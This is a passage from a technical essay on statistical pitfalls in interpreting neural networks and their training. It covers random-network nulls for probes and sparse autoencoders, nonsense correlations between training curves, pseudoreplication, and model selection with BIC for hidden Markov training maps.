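For such cases, Méloux and colleagues propose replacing the shuffled data sets with B null networks, which have random weights. The analyst applies the same method to each null network and compares the trained network's score with theirs using the p-value formula above. The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 null networks for each. The third task used Pythia, a family of language models.

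| Property probed | Trained model | Compared with guessing | Compared with null networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 1,000 sentences | BERT | Every layer better, with large effects | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech, 500 sentences | BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Much better, even before the first layer | Final layers significantly better |

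BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, although the result was not significant. Its advantage over the null networks grew in the later layers, and more sentences might have made it significant. The researchers also caution that the layers that failed the part-of-speech test may still contain part-of-speech information. Much of that information is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

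In the geography test, they randomised the main layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or part of a word. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through the random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random baseline, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations of random variation. The trained layers therefore almost certainly contribute, but most of the geographical information that the probe could read was already in the embeddings.

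The number of null networks limits how small the p-value can be. With 100, it can be no smaller than 1/101, or about 0.0099. An analyst who tests 12 layers separately with a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value below 0.0042, which requires at least 239 null networks. The analyst can use fewer by comparing the trained network's best layer score with the best layer score from each null network. This also corrects for the search across layers, just as recording the best metric in each shuffle corrects for the search across metrics.

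### Four ways an explanation can fail

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four problems that researchers often group together as fragility. The examples here apply them to training metrics.

| Problem | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result reflects chance variation or an uncorrected search | The best of 20 noise metrics has a correlation of 0.34 |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits poorly | A straight line, when both very small and very large weights slow training |
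| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two metrics that always rise and fall together |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The analyst measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A metric predicts slow training, and the analyst says it causes slow training |

Dredging explains only estimation error, which a full count of the comparisons, a permutation test or new data can correct. None of these fixes the other three. If two metrics always move together, training more runs will not show which one matters. The analyst would have to change one while holding the other fixed.

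The problems can combine. The researchers point out that when many explanations fit equally well, a larger search is more likely to turn up a spurious one. They consider this non-identifiability the deepest of the four problems, and a later section covers circuits that have it. Their BERT demonstration combines estimation error, in the uncorrected correlations, with a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made about it. The dead salmon is therefore an imperfect analogy for the probe, because the random network retained information about the reviews, while the fish did not perceive the photographs.

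### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019) had raised a related concern about probing several years earlier. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, they asked whether an accurate probe shows what a network represents or has simply learned the task itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word.

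Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag and keeps it the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Shuffling the tags of all the words in the text independently would be a weaker check. It would leave nothing to memorise, so even a probe that relied entirely on memorisation would do much better on the real task than on the control. The researchers defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

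A linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on the real task and 71.2 percent accurate on the control task, and the difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 percent on the real task and 92.8 percent on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

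They also applied the linear probe to an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors but had not learned to use context:

| Activations probed | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

On probe accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer barely improves on the untrained network. The control task shows a larger difference, because the probe has more trouble identifying individual words from the second layer and so must rely more on other information. The gap in accuracy also depends on the property being probed. When finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the probe scored 79.9 percent on the untrained network, compared with 89.7 and 84.5 percent on the two trained layers.

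In the table, the same type of probe scored between 65 and 76 percent on random tags depending on the activations, so control accuracy reflects how easily the probe can identify words from them as well as its capacity to memorise. This is a weakness in the method, because control accuracy is meant to measure only that capacity, on the assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the same assumption, after a probe that appeared highly selective in other tests scored 74.48 percent on random tags.

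*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds the criticism that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

Control tasks are still in use. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That may be true, but the untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6, so the information need not come from anything the network learned about context.

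Researchers can also design a control to test for a known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffles the success labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their scores were higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

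### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

SAE features raise the same question, because a feature can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had randomised in several ways.

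To score a feature, the researchers had a language model describe it from texts that activate it, then use the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts also activated it. The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. In the largest model, they fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, which prevented any feature from responding consistently to a word.

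The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE instead of the best ones, so selection does not explain this result. The descriptions of the features were also often accurate. A feature in one random network responded to the word "trainers", and a feature in another responded to "small". It would be a mistake to treat a high score as evidence that the network had learned the concept.

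The researchers suggest that random layers preserve structure already present in text. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few active elements from a large set, such as particular words:

x = Dz + noise

Here z is a list of mostly zero values that records which elements are active, and each column of D is the direction of one element. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

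The directions have changed, but the same few elements are active, so an SAE may still separate them. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In small simulations, the researchers found that random networks sometimes seemed to make the data sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

Another measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, whereas those in random networks still responded to only one or a few. Some features in the trained networks responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score does not show that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them. They also cite earlier work in which similar scores separated trained from random one-layer networks,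 and in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

### Which null to use

A random network can hold real information about its input. If a trained network does no better than a random one, it may still hold that information, but the method has found no clear sign that training added to it. A researcher can still use the probe to predict sentiment from activations, although a simple count of words might work just as well. To claim that the network learned to represent sentiment, the researcher needs to show an improvement over the random network.

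Each null removes some possible sources of a result and keeps others:

| Null | What stays the same | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled outcome | The metrics or activations | They are related to the outcome |
| Control task | The network and the identity of each word | The probe does more than memorise words |
| All weights random | The architecture and the input | Training contributed to the result |
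| Main layers random, embeddings trained | The architecture, input and embeddings | The trained layers added something |
| Network trained on other data | The architecture and training method | The content of the training data matters |

A test can be meaningless if its null doesn't match the claim being tested. Méloux and colleagues list random rotation of the activations among the nulls that take little compute. Rotating a linear probe's weights along with the activations leaves its predictions unchanged, so this null cannot test whether training produced the information the probe uses. It can test a claim about individual neurons, because rotation mixes their activations.

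Even with a suitable null, a low p-value may establish very little, because the test rejects the hypothesis that the trained network is one more draw from a set of random networks, which no one believes anyway. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study that compares language models with human brain responses, describes random-weight models as a matched reference for the effect of training, not as a permutation null. Its main comparison, between models trained on stories and models trained in the same way on computer code, tests whether the content of the training data matters.

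Some explanations do change when the weights are random. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) used explanation methods to estimate which inputs influenced the predictions of a model of the Earth's weather and climate. For a hurricane forecast, the explanations from five randomised models resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's explanation. The trained model's explanation therefore depended on what the model had learned, but this does not show that the explanation was correct.

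The choice of null can itself become a form of dredging, as when an analyst tries all five nulls in the table and reports only one that the trained network beats. Méloux and colleagues advise researchers to report which null they used. Choosing it before seeing the scores is safer still.

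## Why training curves correlate with each other

In the running example, each of the 40 runs supplies one convergence time and one value of each metric. Many studies of training instead follow a single run and compare two quantities, such as the size of the weights and the accuracy on a task, across its checkpoints. A run can yield hundreds of checkpoints, but each differs only slightly from the one before. Tests that assume the checkpoints are independent often show a strong relationship between unrelated quantities.

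### Nonsense correlations

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the annual share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the annual death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over the 46 years, and their correlation was 0.95. If the years were independent observations, the standard error would be about 0.147, and the correlation would be more than six standard errors from zero. Yule thought it absurd to suppose that the two were causally related, even indirectly.

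He showed how such correlations arise with two sine waves of the same period, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. The waves are uncorrelated over a full cycle, but over a short stretch both are usually nearly straight, and two sloping straight lines have a correlation of +1 or −1.

Many training curves also rise or fall almost throughout a run. Suppose one quantity grows with the square root of the training step and another with its square. The first grows more and more slowly and the second faster and faster, but their correlation over 100 evenly spaced checkpoints is 0.91. The correlation shows only that both quantities grow during training.

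### Random walks

Two quantities can also correlate strongly when neither has a built-in trend. In a random walk, each value equals the previous value plus an independent random step. Yule made random walks by adding up numbers drawn at random. He compared three types of series, calculating 600 correlations for each type between ten-value samples from pairs of unrelated series. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32 for independent draws and 0.51 for random walks. For smoother series, in which successive steps also resembled each other, more than a third of the correlations were beyond ±0.9.

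Chance correlations between independent random walks stay large even when the series are long. The standard deviation of a chance correlation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when observations are independent, but for two independent random walks it approaches a fixed value of nearly 0.5, as Ernst, Shepp and Wyner proved in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* In their simulation of walks with 10,000 steps, the middle 95 percent of correlations ranged from −0.83 to 0.83. This happens because a long random walk has the same statistical shape as a short one once both are rescaled to the same size, and rescaling does not affect a correlation. The usual significance threshold for a correlation still shrinks as n grows, so extra checkpoints make a false finding look more certain.

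Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the values, does not help much either. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, simulated pairs of independent walks with 2,000 steps. About 40 percent of the ordinary correlations and 37 percent of the Spearman correlations were beyond ±0.5. A conventional 5 percent test of the Spearman correlation wrongly rejected independence about 94 percent of the time. Its cut-off was a correlation of 0.044, but a valid cut-off for random walks would be about 0.81.

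Regressions fail in the same way. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated random walks with 50 values each and regressed one on up to five unrelated others. They ran 100 simulations for each number of covariates and tested each regression at the 5 percent level.

| Unrelated covariates | Regressions with a false positive | Average adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|
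| 1 | 76% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 |

Information criteria do not prevent spurious relationships from being accepted. In a separate set of 100 regressions with one covariate, the absolute t-statistic averaged 4.5, when it should have averaged about 0.8. With 50 observations, BIC accepts a covariate if its absolute t-statistic exceeds about 1.98. The absolute t-statistic exceeded 2 in 77 of the 100 regressions, so BIC would have accepted the covariate in at least 77 of them.

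### Effective sample size

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. A simple model of it, called AR(1), makes each value equal to φ times the previous value plus an independent error. When φ is 0 the values are independent, and when φ is 1 the series is a random walk. For two unrelated AR(1) series with coefficients φ₁ and φ₂, Granger and Newbold quote a formula by Kendall for the variance of their correlation r:

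variance of r ≈ (1/n) · (1 + φ₁φ₂) / (1 − φ₁φ₂)

For independent observations the variance is about 1/n, so the n autocorrelated observations are worth only

n_eff = n · (1 − φ₁φ₂) / (1 + φ₁φ₂)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. Suppose two metrics have a correlation of 0.4 over 100 checkpoints, and both have φ = 0.9. The product φ₁φ₂ is 0.81, so the effective sample size is 100 × 0.19/1.81, or about 10.5. If the analyst treats the checkpoints as independent, the standard error is 0.1 and the p-value is below 0.0001. With the effective sample size, the standard error is 0.31 and the p-value is about 0.2.

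Saving checkpoints more often adds almost no information. If the analyst saves twice as many from the same run, n rises to 200, but neighbouring checkpoints become more alike and φ rises to about 0.95, so the effective sample size is still about 10.5. A longer run does help if φ stays below 1, because the correlation of two independent AR(1) series then approaches a normal distribution around zero. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) restates this known result.

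The formula becomes unreliable when φ is close to 1 and the series is short. Granger and Newbold note that with 20 observations and φ above 0.86, zero is no longer the most likely value of the correlation. With φ = 0.9, the expected R² between two unrelated series is 0.47. At φ = 1, the formula gives an effective sample size of zero, which is too low. Judging by the correlation's limiting standard deviation of nearly 0.5, two random walks of any length have an effective sample size of about five. Five independent pairs of values have a correlation beyond ±0.5 about 39 percent of the time, close to the 40 percent that Xie and Zhu found with 2,000 steps.

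### Counting checkpoints as runs

A related mistake, pseudoreplication, is to count dependent measurements as independent observations. Suppose the analyst of the 40 runs saves 100 checkpoints from each and enters each one as a row, giving 4,000 rows. Convergence time is the same in all 100 rows of a run. Suppose a noise metric is also constant within each run, as the size of the starting weights would be.

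Repeating every row 100 times leaves R² unchanged, because the fitted line and the relative scatter around it stay the same. But λ, twice the gain in log-likelihood, equals −n ln(1 − R²), and n is now 4,000 instead of 40, so λ is 100 times as large. Meanwhile, BIC's bar rises only from ln 40, or 3.69, to ln 4,000, or 8.29. The metric passes if

−4,000 ln(1 − R²) > 8.29

which requires an R² above 0.0021, or a correlation beyond ±0.046. The metric still has only 40 independent values, and chance alone gives 40 independent pairs a correlation at least this strong about 78 percent of the time.

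| Checkpoints per run | Rows | BIC's bar | Correlation needed | Probability that one noise metric passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3.69 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 10 | 400 | 5.99 | 0.12 | 45% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 8.29 | 0.046 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 10.60 | 0.016 | 92% |

If an analyst tests each of the 20 noise metrics alone with BIC and counts the 4,000 rows as the sample size, nearly 16 pass on average, compared with about one if the analyst counts runs. AIC's threshold stays at 2, and a noise metric passes it 89 percent of the time. The best of the 20 metrics typically has a correlation of 0.34, which over 4,000 rows gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A p-value this small is a reason to check what each row represents.

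The inflation is smaller if the metric varies within a run. If a share ρ of the metric's variance comes from differences between runs, and each run has 100 checkpoints, λ is too large by a factor of about 1 + 99ρ. Even when ρ is 0.1, this factor is about 11, and a noise metric passes BIC nearly 40 percent of the time. When the outcome has one value per run, the simplest solution is to give each metric one value per run too, such as its average or its value at a checkpoint chosen in advance.

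### Analysing changes instead of levels

The traditional remedy for two curves from the same run is to correlate their changes from one checkpoint to the next. The changes in a random walk are independent, so ordinary tests work on them. When Granger and Newbold repeated their regressions on changes, the false positive rate fell from 76–96 percent to 2–10 percent. They also cite a regression of British consumption on spending and the money supply, in which the adjusted R² was 0.99 for levels and −0.03 for changes.

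Comparing changes between checkpoints is less reliable when the measurements are noisy. Granger and Newbold added independent noise to each random walk, much as a small test set adds noise to measured accuracy, and found a false positive rate for changes of between 7 and 13 percent. An unusually high reading makes one change too large and the next too small, so successive changes are no longer independent. Noise can also hide a real relationship that develops slowly, because the true change between neighbouring checkpoints may be much smaller than the measurement error.

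Correlating changes instead of levels does not remove a smooth trend either. In the earlier example, one quantity grew with the square root of the training step and the other with its square. The changes in the first shrink throughout training while those in the second grow, so switching from levels to changes replaces a positive nonsense correlation with a negative one of −0.74.

Granger and Newbold don't regard changes as a universal solution. They suggest fitting models to both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

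### Resampling blocks and whole runs

A permutation test that shuffles single checkpoints is invalid because it turns a slowly drifting curve into a jagged one. In *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, Zhu and Xie (2026) studied such a test using distance correlation, which can also detect curved relationships. They proved that the probability of finding a relationship between independent random walks approaches 1 as the walks grow longer. Over 5,000 steps, distance correlation averaged 0.50 for the walks but only 0.025 for their individual steps. For rank correlations, Xie and Zhu showed that tests based on the ordinary bootstrap or the leave-one-out jackknife fail in the same way.

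The block bootstrap preserves some of the dependence by resampling stretches of consecutive checkpoints. To test whether two curves are related, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Divide each curve into blocks, such as five blocks of 20 checkpoints.
2. Draw blocks at random with replacement, separately for each curve, and join them into two new curves of the original length.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new curves, repeat many times, and compare the original correlation with the results.

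Blocks must be long enough to contain most of the autocorrelation. With φ = 0.9, the correlation between values 20 checkpoints apart is about 0.12, so blocks of 20 checkpoints are reasonable. But 100 checkpoints then give only five blocks, too few for a precise result.

The method also assumes that the curve behaves similarly throughout the run, which a random walk does not. In a walk with 2,000 steps, each block of 20 is almost flat compared with the whole curve, so 100 blocks act like 100 nearly independent values. By a rough calculation, the resampled correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.1, while the true standard deviation for independent walks is nearly 0.5. A nominal 5 percent test would therefore give a false positive for unrelated walks about three quarters of the time.

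An analyst with several runs can resample whole runs, keeping each run's checkpoints together. In the example with 4,000 rows, the uncertainty estimate is then based on 40 runs. Resampling still can't remove a trend that every run shares, because the trend appears in every resample.

Zhu and Xie distinguish an association within one pair of paths from dependence between the processes that generated them. The correlation in a single run correctly describes that run's two curves, but it takes many runs with different seeds to tell whether the processes are related. If two metrics are independent random walks, their correlation will be positive under some seeds and negative under others. The average correlation has a standard error of about 0.22 over five seeds and 0.08 over 40. With five seeds, all the correlations have the same sign by chance one time in 16, so agreement among five is only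 modest evidence that the metrics are related.

When two metrics share a trend, an analyst can test whether the trend explains their correlation by pairing the first metric from one run with the second metric from another. Forty runs give 40 matched pairs, each from a single run, and 1,560 mismatched ones. If the mismatched pairs correlate as strongly as the matched ones, the shared trend explains the result. If the matched pairs correlate more strongly, something links the metrics within a run, although it may be a common cause, such as some runs learning faster in general.

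### Smooth shapes from random motion

Drift also affects plots of how a network's weights change during training. Researchers often record the weights at many steps and plot them along the first two principal components, the directions in which the weights vary most. The resulting path is often a smooth arc, which can look like evidence that training follows a simple course with a turning point.

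*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved that a random walk produces the same shapes when it has many more dimensions than steps. In so many dimensions, two random steps are nearly at right angles. If each step has length 1, the inner product of the positions after s and t steps is therefore close to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. These inner products determine the walk's path along each principal component, and they depend almost entirely on s and t, so all such walks give nearly the same PCA plot.

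In a walk of n steps, the position along component k at step t is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and the component's share of the variance is

6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore accounts for about 61 percent of the variance and the first two for 76 percent, although the walk has no preferred direction. The walk moves smoothly from one end of the first component to the other, while moving out and back along the second. Plotting the two together gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

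The researchers then compared this with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. The paths from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component accounted for a larger share of the variance. The researchers interpret this as a random walk with a steady drift. By the middle of training, the variances for a simpler linear classifier looked more like those of a random walk that a constant pull keeps near one point.

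Training is not random, since ResNet-50 reached 71 percent accuracy on held-out images. But a smooth arc is weak evidence of structure in training, because a process with no structure also produces one. The extra variance in the first component is stronger evidence, because a random walk without drift would not produce it.

An analyst can also check a supposed turning point by changing the period they analyse. A real event in training would stay at the same step, but the second component of a random walk turns halfway through any period chosen, at step 500 of 1,000 or step 1,000 of 2,000.

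### The cost of another seed

More seeds would resolve many of these doubts, but large models are expensive to train even once. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a set of language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, so that other researchers could study training. They trained each size once on each of two versions of the same text collection and saved 154 checkpoints per model. This gives 2,464 checkpoints but only 16 runs, and no two of those runs differ only in their seed.

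One of their findings shows the limits of this design. After about 65,000 training steps, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose terms were more common in the training data. The researchers compared questions at each checkpoint, so this is not a nonsense correlation between two curves. But the evidence for when this change happens comes from very few runs, and the models all saw the data in the same order, so it can't show whether a different order would have moved the change.

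A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token of text. By that rule, training all eight sizes once on 300 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10²² operations. A single Nvidia A100, the chip Biderman and colleagues used, would need roughly 100,000 hours at 40 percent of its peak speed. Training all eight sizes with 25 seeds each would take about 2.5 million chip-hours.

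Training the 70-million-parameter Pythia model with 25 seeds takes about 7 percent as much computation as training all eight Pythia sizes once. Researchers have since trained small Pythia models with several seeds. These models, called the PolyPythias, are covered in the next section. Researchers can use small models to test a relationship across seeds before looking for it in a single large run, but a relationship that holds at 70 million parameters may not hold at 12 billion.

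## Explaining why training runs differ

Training with many seeds produces independent runs to compare, but the analyst must still choose how to reduce each run to a few numbers. Hu and colleagues measured 14 weight metrics in 40 runs per task, and they describe their choices in enough detail to show where selection can occur.

### From metrics to a map of training

They first rescaled each metric within each run to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes differences in overall level between runs and leaves differences in how the metrics change during training.

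Hu and colleagues then fitted a hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence as moves between a small number of unobserved states. Each state has its own typical metric values and probabilities of moving to the other states. They used only the metrics to fit the model, not accuracy or convergence time. This is an important safeguard because, unlike the analyst in the running example, they defined the states without looking at the outcome.

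They fitted the model to 32 runs and chose the number of states that gave the lowest BIC on the other eight. For the addition task, this gave six states. They drew the states and the moves between them as a diagram, which they call a training map. The fastest of three example runs went straight from state 1, where all runs begin, to state 3, where they reach low loss. The slower two went through state 2, or through state 5 and then state 2.

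Hu and colleagues labelled each move with the three metrics, out of 14, that most affect the assignment of a checkpoint to the new state. The L2 norm of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the fastest route, which moves directly to state 3, and by 0.59 and 2.08 on the first moves of the two slower routes. The researchers describe the fast route's drop as "just-right", but it is easy to read too much into this. Even if a metric had nothing to do with speed, the fastest of three routes would have the middle value one time in three. The rest of the time, it would have the highest or lowest value, which would also be easy to explain afterwards.

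However, the L2 norm has independent support. Hu and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues had already reduced the delay in grokking by keeping the norm fixed during training, and had induced grokking on new tasks by choosing an unfavourable norm.

The labels also depend on the formula that ranks the metrics. Hu and colleagues replaced that formula after a reader found a significant error in an earlier version of the paper.

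### Runs or checkpoints as the sample size

Neither the number of parameters nor the sample size n in the BIC penalty is straightforward here. With six states and 14 metrics, the model has 84 means, 30 free probabilities of moving between states and 5 free probabilities of starting in each state. The remaining parameters depend on how the model describes the spread of the metrics in each state. If the metrics vary independently within a state (a diagonal covariance), the model needs 84 variances, for a total of 203 parameters. If they can be correlated (a full covariance), it needs 630 variances and covariances, for a total of 749.

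Hu and colleagues do not state which form they used. The demonstration of their software on the PyPI page for *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* uses the diagonal form.

The sample size could be the number of runs or the number of checkpoints. The Python library hmmlearn, which implements hidden Markov models, uses the number of rows of data (Gemfury, *hmmlearn / base.py*), so every checkpoint counts. The table gives the penalty for adding a seventh state, assuming each of the eight held-out runs has 1,000 checkpoints.

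| Covariance | Extra parameters | Penalty if n = 8 runs | Penalty if n = 8,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 41 | 85 | 368 |
| Full | 132 | 274 | 1,186 |

Counting checkpoints gives a larger penalty, but it does not correct for pseudoreplication, because the gains in log-likelihood grow faster still.

The model assumes that the checkpoints within a state are independent draws around the same average. A metric that drifts steadily breaks this assumption, and extra states improve the fit by cutting the drift into shorter steps. For a single metric that rises in a straight line, going from six equal steps to seven lowers −2 ln L by about 0.31 per checkpoint, or about 2,500 over 8,000 checkpoints. BIC's penalty for the seventh state is only 135 points in this one-metric model. Selecting by BIC would therefore keep adding states even though training has no stages.

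This may be why a version of the model that used only the L2 norm had 15 states on the addition task. K-means clustering, which ignores the order of the checkpoints, produced 16. The number of states therefore depends heavily on the kind of model.

Neither the number of runs nor the number of checkpoints is the right n for every parameter. A run starts only once and usually makes each move between states only once or a few times, so information about the starting state and the moves grows with the number of runs. If the checkpoints within a state were independent, information about the state's average metric values would grow with the number of checkpoints.

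BIC's derivation assumes the maximised likelihood on the data used for fitting, but here the likelihood is computed on held-out runs. A held-out likelihood already falls when extra states fit only the runs used for fitting, so adding the full BIC penalty favours small models even more. This suits the researchers' stated aim of an interpretable model, but it means that six is not an estimate of how many stages training has.

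### Why BIC's penalty is wrong for hidden states

BIC's usual penalty would not be justified even if the observations were independent and the value of n were clear. The penalty relies on the well-fitting parameter values concentrating around a single best point, which does not happen in a hidden Markov model with more states than are needed to describe the data.

Suppose six states describe the data perfectly and the analyst fits seven. The fit stays perfect if the seventh state is a copy of another one, or if no run enters it, whatever its means and covariances are. The best-fitting parameter values therefore form a large connected set instead of a single point.

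Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if it meets two conditions. Different parameter values must always give different probability distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters, must be positive definite. All other models are singular, including neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions and hidden Markov models.

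For a singular model, the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood is approximately

n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ ln n

where n·Lₙ(w₀) is the negative log-likelihood at the best possible parameter values and λ is the real log canonical threshold. This number measures how quickly the volume of well-fitting parameter values shrinks as the data accumulate. For a regular model with k parameters, λ is k/2, which gives the BIC penalty after doubling. For a singular model it can be much smaller. In one of Watanabe's examples, a neural network with three parameters, λ is 3/4 instead of 3/2, so BIC charges twice as much as it should.

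The difference can be far larger for a redundant state. The seventh state goes unused if just seven probabilities are close to zero: one for starting in it and one for entering it from each of the other six. The remaining 125 of the 132 extra parameters can take any value. By a rough calculation, the correct penalty is therefore at most 7 ln n, while BIC's is 132 ln n. This error biases BIC against adding a state, which is the opposite of the error from drifting metrics.

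Replacing k/2 with λ is difficult because λ depends on the true distribution, which the analyst does not know. To find the correct penalty for a seven-state model, the analyst would first need to know whether the true model has four, five or six states. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, call this a paradox of circular reasoning. They approximate each model's marginal likelihood by averaging over the smaller models that might be true, giving more weight to those the data support.

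Their criterion doesn't require sampling from a posterior distribution, but it requires theoretical values of λ for the models in question, as *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) explains. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, object that this requirement limits the problems the criterion can handle.

Watanabe's alternative, WBIC, does not require λ. The analyst raises the likelihood to the power 1/ln n, which flattens it, and combines it with the prior to form a modified posterior. WBIC is the average of the ordinary negative log-likelihood over that posterior. It has the same leading terms as the negative log marginal likelihood, and for regular models it agrees with BIC apart from the factor of 2.

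A related criterion, WAIC, replaces AIC when the aim is prediction, according to *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025).

Neither Watanabe's criterion nor Drton and Plummer's solves the problem of dependent checkpoints. Watanabe's proof assumes independent observations, so the analyst would have to treat each run as one observation. The proof concerns large samples, and 40 runs are very few for a model with hundreds of parameters. It also needs a technical condition that can fail when the model is singular and no parameter values reproduce the truth exactly, which is likely for training curves. A simpler approach is to compare models by their unpenalized log-likelihood on whole held-out runs, repeat this with different splits, and check whether the same slow states reappear.

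### Predicting convergence time from the states

Hu and colleagues next calculated the share of checkpoints each run spent in each state and used linear regression to predict the run's convergence time from these shares. They call a state a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and its coefficient is positive, meaning that runs that spend more time there tend to converge later. They recommend interpreting coefficients only when the regression is statistically significant.

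The table compares their R² with the average R² that noise would produce with 40 runs. The shares add up to 1, so a model with six states has only five free covariates, and noise gives an average R² of 5/39.

| Task | States | Average R² from noise | Reported R² | Does the map fork? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | 0.13 | 0.977 | Yes |
| Sparse parities | 6 | 0.13 | 0.961 | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | 0.10 | 0.905 | Yes |
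| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | 0.05 | 0.514 | No |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.094 | No |
| MNIST | 6 | 0.13 | 0.049 | No |

In the sparse parities task, a network has to learn which 3 of 40 input bits matter. CIFAR-100 and MNIST are image classification tasks. The first four regressions have p-values below 0.001, so they would easily remain significant after correcting for six tests. The last two are no better than noise, and Hu and colleagues are right not to interpret them.

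Chance can't explain an R² of 0.977, but part of the fit may follow from how the variables are defined. If all runs last equally long and each enters its final state when it converges, the share of time spent outside the final state equals the convergence time divided by the length of the run. R² is then 1, even if no state affects how fast a run converges. A permutation test would not reveal this, because shuffling the convergence times also breaks the link created by the definitions.

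The coefficients for modular addition fit this explanation. They are 0.98 for the starting state and 1.19 and 0.95 for the two detour states, but between −0.20 and 0.18 for the other three. Hu and colleagues say that they are not forecasting convergence from earlier steps. A better test of whether a detour predicts slow learning would use only the shares up to a fixed early step.

The sign of a coefficient is also less informative than it seems. The shares always sum to 1, so if the regression includes a constant, the analyst can add the same number to every coefficient, subtract it from the constant and get the same predictions. Only differences between coefficients then have a clear meaning. In destabilised CIFAR-100, all five coefficients are positive, so whether a state counts as a detour depends only on whether some runs skip it.

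### Creating and removing slow states

Hu and colleagues also changed the training process to see whether they could create or remove the detours. For modular addition, they added layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, and reduced the batch size from 2,048 examples to 256. The network converged about 30 times faster, the runs became similar, and the fork in the map disappeared.

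For CIFAR-100 they instead removed batch normalisation and residual connections, two standard features that stabilise training. The map then split into a fast branch and a slow one. The fast branch, which 29 of the 40 runs took at some point, had an average convergence time of 3,530 steps. The slow branch, which 12 runs took, averaged 7,260.

These interventions are much stronger evidence than the regressions, because a metric that fit 40 runs by chance would not let researchers add and remove variation at will. The interventions show that the training set-up controls how much runs differ, but not that entering a detour state delays a run, since instability could cause both the detour and the delay. Each intervention also changed two things at once. A more direct test would be to alter a run's metrics as it enters the slow state and see whether it converges sooner.

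### Searching for measures that predict generalisation

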